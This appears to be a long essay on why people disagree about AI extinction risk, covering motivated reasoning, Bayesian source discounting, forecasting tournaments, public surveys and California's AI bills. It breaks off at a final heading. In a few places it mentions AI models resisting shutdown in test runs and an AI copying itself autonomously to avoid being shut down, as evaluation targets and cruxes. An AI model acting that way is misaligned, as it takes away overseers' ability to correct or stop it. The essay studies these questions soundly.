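Most of these biases were larger in the more informed students, presumably because informed people can think of more objections. The comparison rests on groups of only about 20 students, and in one of the four tests of argument ratings the least informed were just as biased. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that experts are unbiased about AI risk because they know the field, whether they dismiss the risk or are alarmed by it.

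Taber and Lodge also reported that a balanced set of arguments left the best-informed students with more extreme opinions, by 27% on average for affirmative action. Later work casts doubt on how general this effect is. In New Instruments' *The Fairest Test*, a researcher who had expected something similar in studies of covid-19 misinformation reports that beliefs often moved towards the evidence, even among sceptics. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* draws the conclusion in its title from experiments on Barack Obama's health-care law. Someone who criticises a warning about AI may therefore still be moving towards it, though more slowly than she would move towards a reassurance.

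Most people want to think of themselves as fair, so a motivated reader needs some room for interpretation, which a vague number provides. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found that when a numerical range left unclear which values were more likely, people's motives and worldviews affected how they read it. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and intelligence, but it weakened when they made the correct reading clear.

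A reader who wants reassurance can take the AI Impacts survey's middle range of 1% to 25% as "about 1%", and one who is already alarmed can take it as "up to 25%". Hubinger's ">10%" is open to even more interpretations because it has no stated upper limit. Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range for official statistics reduces trust in the speaker only slightly, so the remedy is to keep the range and say which part of it is most likely.

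### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people often doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 55% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy relied on the free market, for example on new green technology, but only 22% did when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

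Liberals behaved similarly when they disliked the remedy. In an experiment on violent break-ins, Campbell and Kay proposed either looser or tighter gun laws as the solution. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the number of break-ins when the solution was looser laws.

These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Assuming 30 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the 95% confidence interval for the 33-point difference is about 10 to 56 points. The effect would then probably be real, but it could be less than a third of the reported size.

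*Not My Pandemic* (2021) extends Campbell and Kay's idea to covid-19 in an experiment with 438 people. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the experimenters emphasised government regulation, and liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the experimenters emphasised market solutions. Only the result for conservatives supports the idea directly, because opposing the authorisation of a vaccine isn't the same as doubting the risks of the disease.

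Proposed remedies for AI risk range from testing models before release to an international halt. If solution aversion works here too, people who dislike regulation will give a lower estimate of the danger after reading about a halt than after reading about testing, although neither proposal is evidence about how dangerous AI would be without it. Research on a related idea about climate change gives campaigners reason to doubt that offering sceptics a more congenial remedy would be enough. Earlier studies suggested that conservatives respond better to environmental appeals that invoke conservative values. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that research, published by Voit and colleagues in 2026, in which the appeals didn't narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.

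### Discounting a warning without bias

Source discounting means giving a warning less weight because the speaker might have issued it whether or not it was true. Suppose a listener puts the chance that the risk from AI is high at 10%. She thinks that an AI company insider would warn the public with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2. When the insider warns, her credence becomes

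(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

If she thinks the insider would warn with probability 0.8 either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she stays at 10%. She has followed the rules of probability exactly, whether or not she likes the conclusion. A different opinion of the insider could lead to a different result.

| What the listener thinks of the insider | Chance of a warning if risk is high | Chance of a warning if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Her credence after the warning |
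|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns more readily when the risk is high | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 18% |
| Tends to exaggerate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Would warn in any case | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| Rarely warns, and almost never without cause | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |

The last row helps to explain why resignations attract so much attention. Zvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Like Coxon's, his resignation is a sign of sincerity, but the figure of 0.05 covers honest mistakes as well as lies. If O'Callahan could easily have become just as worried had the risk been low, for instance because the same arguments would have seemed just as convincing, his resignation shouldn't change the listener's view much.

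Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if the speakers reached their views independently. Three independent warnings from insiders, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 8 and raise the listener's probability from 10% to 47%. If all three insiders read the same books and discussed them with each other, the second and third warnings add little evidence.

A warning can also change what listeners think of the speaker. Suppose two listeners think an insider is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist. A careful insider warns with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low, while an alarmist always warns. After the warning, a listener who had put the chance of high risk at 10% is about 85% sure that the insider is an alarmist, while one who had put it at 60% is about 66% sure. Both also raise their estimates of that chance, to about 15% and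 71%. They update by the same rule, so the sceptic distrusts the speaker more because of a lower starting estimate of the risk.

Something like this might explain part of what Taber and Lodge found. They acknowledge that trusting one's own considered opinion over new information can be reasonable, especially when political opponents have chosen it. They add that people who interpret every new fact to fit what they already believe can't respond to the world at all.

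The listener's estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 are judgements too, and her hopes can influence them. One check is whether she treats reassurance the same way. If she ignores Hubinger because a safety researcher would warn her regardless, she should also ignore an investor in AI companies who would reassure her regardless. If she discounts only the warning, she needs another reason to treat the two differently.

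### Why many experiments can't tell the two apart

Both explanations fit into one equation, which is a simplified version of a model in Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio × *m*

The likelihood ratio reflects what the listener thinks of the speaker, while the factor *m* reflects what she wants to be true. This factor is 1 for an unbiased listener and below 1 for one who dislikes the conclusion. An experimenter who sees only that people resisted an unwelcome message can't tell whether they had a low likelihood ratio or a low *m*.

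Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, identify a confound in two common designs for studying politically motivated reasoning. In one, participants read about identical research methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome result. In the other, they read identical information endorsed by either their own party or its rival. If participants think less of the unwelcome version, experimenters often conclude that political motives affected their reasoning. Tappin and colleagues object that the two versions also differ in other ways that affect reasoning. An unwelcome result is often one that the participant already had grounds to think unlikely, and she may have learned from experience to distrust the rival party. Druckman and McGrath (2019) make much the same point about climate change, arguing that someone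 who wants to be accurate but trusts different sources can react to evidence just as a motivated reasoner would.

Campbell and Kay's climate experiment avoids some of this, because every participant read the same forecast and only the policy changed. But readers may guess from the policy who is speaking. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax may suspect that a carbon-tax campaigner chose the forecast because it was alarming. He would then assign the forecast a lower likelihood ratio, as well as being less enthusiastic about the remedy.

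Thaler designed an experiment that fixed the likelihood ratio at 1. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers, for example about crime under Obama, and had them choose a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Each participant then received a message that the true answer was above or below her number. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and she had to estimate the probability that it came from the truthful one. She had judged "above" and "below" equally likely, so neither message was evidence about which source had sent it. An unbiased person would therefore give the same estimate after either message.

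About 1,000 Americans answered questions on nine political subjects, including refugees, gun laws and climate change. They thought messages favourable to their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than unfavourable ones (standard error 0.6 points). The difference was clear for eight of the nine subjects and larger among strong partisans, and Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later. On these subjects, people trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them. Thaler checked whether participants had reported their middle estimates carelessly and thinks this unlikely to explain the results.

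So motivated reasoning exists even where distrust of a particular speaker can't explain it, but the effect is modest. If the 9 points lie evenly around 50%, people gave favourable messages a 54.5% chance of being true and unfavourable ones 45.5%, which makes *m* about 1.2 for a welcome conclusion and 1/1.2, or 0.83, for an unwelcome one. If the listener in the worked example has a bias of that size against the warning, she multiplies her ratio of 2 by 0.83 and ends at about 16% instead of 18%. If she has no bias but thinks the insider would have warned in any case, she stays at 10%. On these figures, distrust of the speaker weakens the warning about four times as much as wishful thinking does. The founder of an AI company might have a much stronger motive than Thaler's participants, and for him wishful thinking could have the larger effect.

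Researchers could adapt Thaler's design to AI by asking questions with known answers, such as the percentage of test runs in which a certain model resisted being shut down. Asking about p(doom) would not work, because nobody could tell participants the right answer. Participants who found "lower than you guessed" more believable than "higher" would be showing that they want to think AI is safe, and the opposite pattern would suggest that they want to think it is dangerous. To test for solution aversion, the researchers could first have some participants read a proposal to ban larger models and others a proposal to fund safety research. If a dislike of bans affects beliefs, the first group should find "lower" more believable than the second group does.

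Researchers need to measure source discounting separately. They could ask participants how likely the speaker would have been to give the same warning if the risk were low. They could also adapt the design of *Controversy matters*, a 2017 study of how advocacy affects a scientist's credibility. Its participants read an opinion piece by a Dr. Wilson on the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he gave only information, in others he also asked for a law to warn the public, and in the rest he asked for a law to regulate the problem. Replacing Dr. Wilson with an AI researcher could show whether calling for regulation reduces trust in the speaker, belief in the danger, or both.

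### Party and money in the dispute over AI

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote that he thought most doubts about superintelligence were then part of an honest debate. But he expected that AI companies could develop a strong financial motive to promote such doubts, as tobacco companies did with the dangers of smoking, and that they would probably succeed because the subject is so uncertain.

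Eight years later, events have only partly matched what Baum expected. The Trump administration did attack the warnings, and Forlini reported that it did so partly out of concern for the stock market. But employees of AI companies gave many of the warnings, and the public doesn't seem to have become very sceptical. Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties want immediate government action on AI, even after being reminded of the risk from China. Zvi also quotes an enthusiastic observer of a Senate hearing on rogue AI, who said that every senator wanted new legislation and much stricter liability for developers. One of the most prominent senators was Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican.

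Most Republicans want the government to step in, which is some evidence against widespread solution aversion on AI. We wouldn't expect that if dislike of regulation already led most of them to deny the danger, as Campbell and Kay suggest it does for climate change. But the question about survival was only whether AI "could" pose a threat, and a voter can agree with that while thinking the threat unlikely. AI also ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, so many of them may not have thought about how a remedy would affect them. Solution aversion might appear once Congress debates a particular bill and people find out whether they would lose money or a service they like.

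The effect of financial interest is harder to establish. Suppose a survey found that people who own AI shares worry less about extinction. They might be playing down the danger to protect their investment, but people who think AI is safe are also more likely to buy the shares. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or find some whose stake in AI changed for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as an inheritance.

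### Motives among the people who warn

People who give warnings also have motives, some of which favour alarm. Mountain rescuers say mountains are dangerous partly because they have seen accidents and partly because people who thought mountains were safe never joined. Similarly, people tend to choose AI safety work because they are already worried, so a safety team is worried partly because of who joined it.

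The number of potential speakers matters too. Suppose that 1,000 people work at a company and that each has a 1% chance of warning the public even if the risk is low. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

A warning from somebody at the company is then almost certain in either case, so a listener should learn very little from it. She would learn more from the share of staff who are worried. That share is hard to find out because, as Zvi says, companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He uses this to argue against the charge that the warnings are marketing, and the argument is good if he is right about the pressure. But the same pressure probably means the public hears mostly from people worried enough to resist it.

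Someone who has joined a field may want to keep believing that it matters. Thaler found that participants were also biased towards favourable messages about their own performance in his experiment, although a separate analysis showed this bias consistently only in men. A researcher who has spent ten years trying to prevent a catastrophe would have a similar reason to welcome evidence that it was a real possibility. Her friends and colleagues may also share the belief, which could make it harder to give up than an abstract opinion.

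The writer Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, suggests that enjoyment is one motive for the warnings. He thinks imagining the end of the world is "a little bit *fun*" because it lets people see themselves as heroes in a war against machines, and that safety researchers can't admit this. He bases this on the tone of their writing and the vividness of their scenarios, which are weak evidence of how they feel. There is also an obvious motive for rejecting the warnings, since nearly everyone would prefer to believe that their children will grow up. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are "wishful" in general, and that technology executives may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do, which would lead them to underestimate the risk to themselves, whatever they say in public.

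Other critics look at how people who are worried about AI behave. The Irish Times asks why anyone would pay into a pension if there were a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the 2030 World Cup, a deadline six years earlier than Hubinger's. However, a 60-year-old in a rich country has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying within ten years. If she keeps saving, we don't conclude that she is unaware of the risk, because she will probably need the money. Pension contributions are therefore almost no evidence of whether Hubinger believes his 10%. They would be stronger evidence about someone like Marcus Williams, who reportedly puts the risk at 70% within three years.

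Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers are sincere and asks why they have so much trouble convincing people of it. He writes that Hubinger sounds like someone announcing that many Anthropic employees enjoy a card game. He also cites Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who wrote a long, carefully qualified post giving perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally within a year. Wennerberg writes that if he thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind. That is a stronger belief than either man expressed, because Hubinger was speaking of a decade and Shlegeris included wars and other collateral damage as well as death. Wennerberg is probably right about how the tone strikes people outside the field, who have no experience of researchers talking this way, though surgeons and air traffic controllers also stay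 calm about deadly risks.

He contrasts them with the protest group Stop AI, whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and in some cases lived in homeless shelters. He says nobody would accuse them of not meaning it, though one could accuse them of being mad. Listeners can therefore take a speaker's calm as a sign of insincerity and distress as a sign of a cult. A listener who dismisses the warning either way isn't learning anything from the speaker's conduct.

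## What studies find about why people disagree on AI risk

One person might give a 20% chance that AI will end civilisation this century, while another gives 0.1%. The second person may never have heard the case for worry, may know it well but start from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes, or may not want it to be true. Other people who reject a warning hardly dispute the risk but think something else is more urgent.

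The best explanation seems to depend on who is disagreeing. Among people who have studied the subject for weeks or years, different starting assumptions explain the most disagreement. Members of the public who reject the warnings most often cite competing priorities. Lack of knowledge seems to matter mainly for newcomers. The evidence about motive is indirect.

### A tournament that changed few minds

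From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI and other dangers forecast threats to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They explained their reasoning and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI.

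*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views. Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the argument about AI in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people considered the recent advances hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. So the superforecasters might have stayed near 0.38% because nobody had given them a good enough reason to change their forecast.

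### Lack of knowledge

The institute designed a follow-up partly to test that possibility. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. They also recruited eleven worried participants, whom they expected to put the chance above 10%, mostly through the funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

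The two groups argued for eight weeks in the spring of 2023, on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays about AI risk, and most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

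The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion explained little of even this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out.

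Ignorance of the arguments probably doesn't explain this disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best points on both sides, each described the other's case much as the other group did. People can state an argument without understanding it deeply, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But a sceptic who has spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject and can explain why others are worried doesn't lack information in the ordinary sense.

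*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives more weight to ignorance as an explanation. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that self-protection and resources help with almost any goal, well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

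People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Opinion could also affect familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary than people who think the danger is nonsense.

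A few safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation by themselves. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that the risks are overstated, about 1.7 points below everyone else. Suppose, as a guess, that they scored two points higher on familiarity, where the scale runs from 0 to 4, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. The standard deviation of opinion was 1.19. If familiarity made no difference to opinion either among safety researchers or among the rest, the correlation across the whole sample would still be

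−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18

Field came closer to testing cause and effect by randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid story about the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and people reacted to Aschenbrenner's story much as they did to the Wired article. This is weak evidence against the view that ignorance causes doubt, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and reading a short excerpt is not equivalent to years of reading.

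An hour of argument raised some newcomers' estimates of AI risk. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

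So arguments can change the minds of people who haven't heard them before. But these newcomers weren't sceptics, since they started about as worried as everyone else and the median estimate before the talk was already between 40% and 60%. The study also had no control group, one of its two authors gave the talk, and people who answered the same question again straight afterwards may have sensed which answer the speaker would like. Familiarity made no clear difference before the talk, which also counts against Field's explanation, as does AI Impacts' earlier finding that researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the rest.

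### Different starting assumptions

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed about more than their estimates of catastrophe suggest.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final answer) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
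| Chance that AI outperforms people at the mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The severe harms in the fourth question included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Agreement over a thousand years may not mean much, because nobody can forecast that far ahead with any confidence. The agreement about powerful AI is more informative. If we assume that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe until it is that powerful, then

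P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Dividing the first row of the table by the third gives about 0.13% for the sceptics' second factor and about 23% for the worried group's. The rows are medians from different questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that nearly all of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do. Koçak and colleagues likewise traced podcast guests' disagreement about existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect.

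According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and that rapid extinction is therefore unlikely. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. Both groups were reasoning from the past, but they chose different reference classes. Evidence can still affect this choice, and one worried participant gave a lower estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans had appeared.

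The groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the worried participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. One worried participant, under the alias Yael, summarised the sceptics' view as "extinction looks conjunctive" and Yael's own as "non-extinction looks conjunctive", where "conjunctive" means requiring several things to happen together. Either side can therefore use Pinker's point about multiplying dubious assumptions, but they first have to decide which outcome to treat as the default.

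Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the sceptics and the worried participants closer together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

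That sounds like stubbornness, but part of it is arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If a sceptic now says 0.1% and there is a chance *q* that new evidence will take her to 1% or more, then

*q* × 1% ≤ 0.1%

so *q* can't exceed 10%. She can be perfectly willing to change her mind and still expect that she probably won't. The organisers also asked about each crux separately, so they don't know how far several surprising answers together would move anyone.

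The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of AI seeking power or resisting shutdown would make them more worried. The worried group cared more about whether alignment research succeeded. Much of the evidence that would reassure or alarm one group would therefore not change the other group's view.

### Why surprise at AI progress doesn't settle the dispute

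Rapid progress in AI looks like evidence against sceptics if they assume that the world changes slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. Four of these concern AI benchmarks, which are three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given the actual results on these four an average chance of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

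Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress since the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, whose median expert predicted that the best AI system in 2026 would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded from newer benchmark results that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The experts had not necessarily ruled such progress out, however. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts reflected disagreement between experts, and the other half each expert's own uncertainty.

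People who underestimated AI have not necessarily underestimated the risk of extinction. The tournament's participants were about equally accurate on short-term questions whether they thought extinction likely or not. And if a sceptic who gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 became certain that it would arrive, and changed nothing else, her estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

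Superforecasters on the newer panel expect faster progress than its experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. If superforecasters still give low estimates of extinction, expecting slow progress can't be the main reason.

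Fast progress might also matter by changing when sceptics expect AI to become powerful. The median sceptic in the collaboration thought AI would not become the main force in the world until 2450. If fast progress convinced her that this would happen in 2060, she should probably raise her estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, because there would be forty years in which one could follow and less time to prepare for it. How much she should raise it depends on whether she thinks such an AI would want to harm people or be able to, which she can't learn from scores on programming problems.

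The results are consistent with the general assumption that the world changes slowly. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Superforecasters and experts also greatly overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The assumption of slow change usually works, but AI was an exception, and the two groups disagree about how large an exception it will be.

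### Competing priorities

People who give low estimates can still take the danger seriously. Many sceptics in the collaboration found their own figures worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies just as they would to a 25% chance. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

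Members of the public can also take the risk seriously without wanting to put it first. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey that put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people and asked them to explain their answers. Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and a comment could fall into more than one.

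| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Of the people who disagreed, 23.4% called the extinction risk unrealistic, and very few compared it to science fiction. If the new sample's reasons also applied to the 26% who disagreed in the first survey, only about 6% of Americans would have rejected the statement because they thought AI would not cause extinction. This estimate is rough, because the new sample wasn't representative and Rethink Priorities warns against comparing it with the first survey. It also leaves out people who doubt the risk but didn't mention this or agreed with the statement anyway.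 When Rethink Priorities asked the public in another survey how likely AI was to cause extinction, 13% said there was no chance, and the median answer was 15%.

The statement's wording probably inflated the share of people who mentioned other priorities, because it compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to the comparison, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", but someone who disagrees with it might still support strict rules for AI. Climate change also came up often. Among people younger than the median age, 43.3% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older people.

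Those who said "not yet" often treated the weakness of current AI as reason enough to wait. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down text messages. Another recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later we were still here. Showing them a more capable system might answer the objection that AI is too weak, but it wouldn't answer someone who believes the risk is real and would rather spend the money on the climate.

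### Motive

Psychologists would expect some motivated scepticism in a dispute like this, and Karger and colleagues suspect a related bias among the tournament's participants. Four months of discussion moved neither side. They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants were good Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about distant events, where they risked little embarrassment if wrong. They add that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

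This evidence may point to bias, but it has other explanations. People who start with very different views can still disagree after updating correctly on the same evidence. Someone who expects danger only from superintelligence has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. People can also overestimate how many others agree with them because they spend their time with those who do, as McCluskey admitted he had. And the pattern concerns people who give warnings, so it doesn't show that people who reject the warnings are biased.

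People may also disagree out of loyalty to a group. In the adversarial collaboration, members of both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds about AI by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, because a trusted peer who changes her mind has probably seen something new. But they acknowledge that people might also follow their friends to fit in, and that they couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

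Personality could also play a part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* mentions that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which may mean they were more conscientious. But recruitment could easily explain this. The sceptics had all come through a long forecasting tournament, and the organisers had picked them partly for the quality of their written reasoning, while most of the worried participants were recruited through recommendations.

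Asking people directly is unlikely to reveal their motives, because they may not know them. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may have come up with their reasons after making up their minds, and might still disagree even if someone answered every objection they wrote down.

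## What governments accept as evidence

Suppose an experienced engineer tells a mayor that he thinks the town's bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing this year. The mayor trusts him, but shops on the far side will lose customers if she closes the bridge, and the shopkeepers have no reason to share her trust. They will ask what he measured. She can show them cracks if he found any, but if he has only a feeling, she will struggle to defend closing the bridge to the council or a judge, even though it may be the right decision.

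Narayanan and Kapoor think a government can't legitimately rely on a probability that nobody can explain, and an official who restricts AI because of an estimate like Hubinger's would be doing that. Eric Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor, called some extinction scenarios handwaving in the CNN article that Scripps News carried. He accepts such talk in casual conversation or debate, but said that legislation requires a "chain of physical evidence, measurable consequences and measurable evidence".

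Xing's standard suits dangers that leave survivors. Governments agreed on the main chemical weapons treaties, for example, after armies had used the weapons and everyone could see the results. With extinction, officials can measure only the early links in the chain, such as whether a model resists being shut down. They have to decide how many links are enough for the action they are considering. The mayor needs less evidence to send divers to inspect the bridge than to close it, and less to close it for a week than to demolish it.

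### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about the largest AI models. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The technology industry objected that the bill could drive companies out of California and hinder innovation (Reuters, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

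In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California might well need its own approach, but that "it must be based on empirical evidence and science". He insisted that any solution be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably meaning a study of what models can do and how fast that is changing. He did not ask for proof of harm first. He agreed with Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

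Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risk. He argued that it would have applied strict rules to a large system doing something harmless, and that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But Newsom gave no evidence about small models either, so he was using one unproven danger as a reason not to regulate another. People who demand evidence often ask for it only from whoever proposes a change, in this case Wiener.

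After the veto, Newsom asked the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others to help with the trajectory analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He also told state agencies to expand their assessment of catastrophic risks from AI. A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to be able to switch off their models. Models had become more capable by then, but nobody had found a way to derive the probability of a catastrophe. The bigger change was in the bill, which now mostly required companies to provide information.

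### The evidence dilemma

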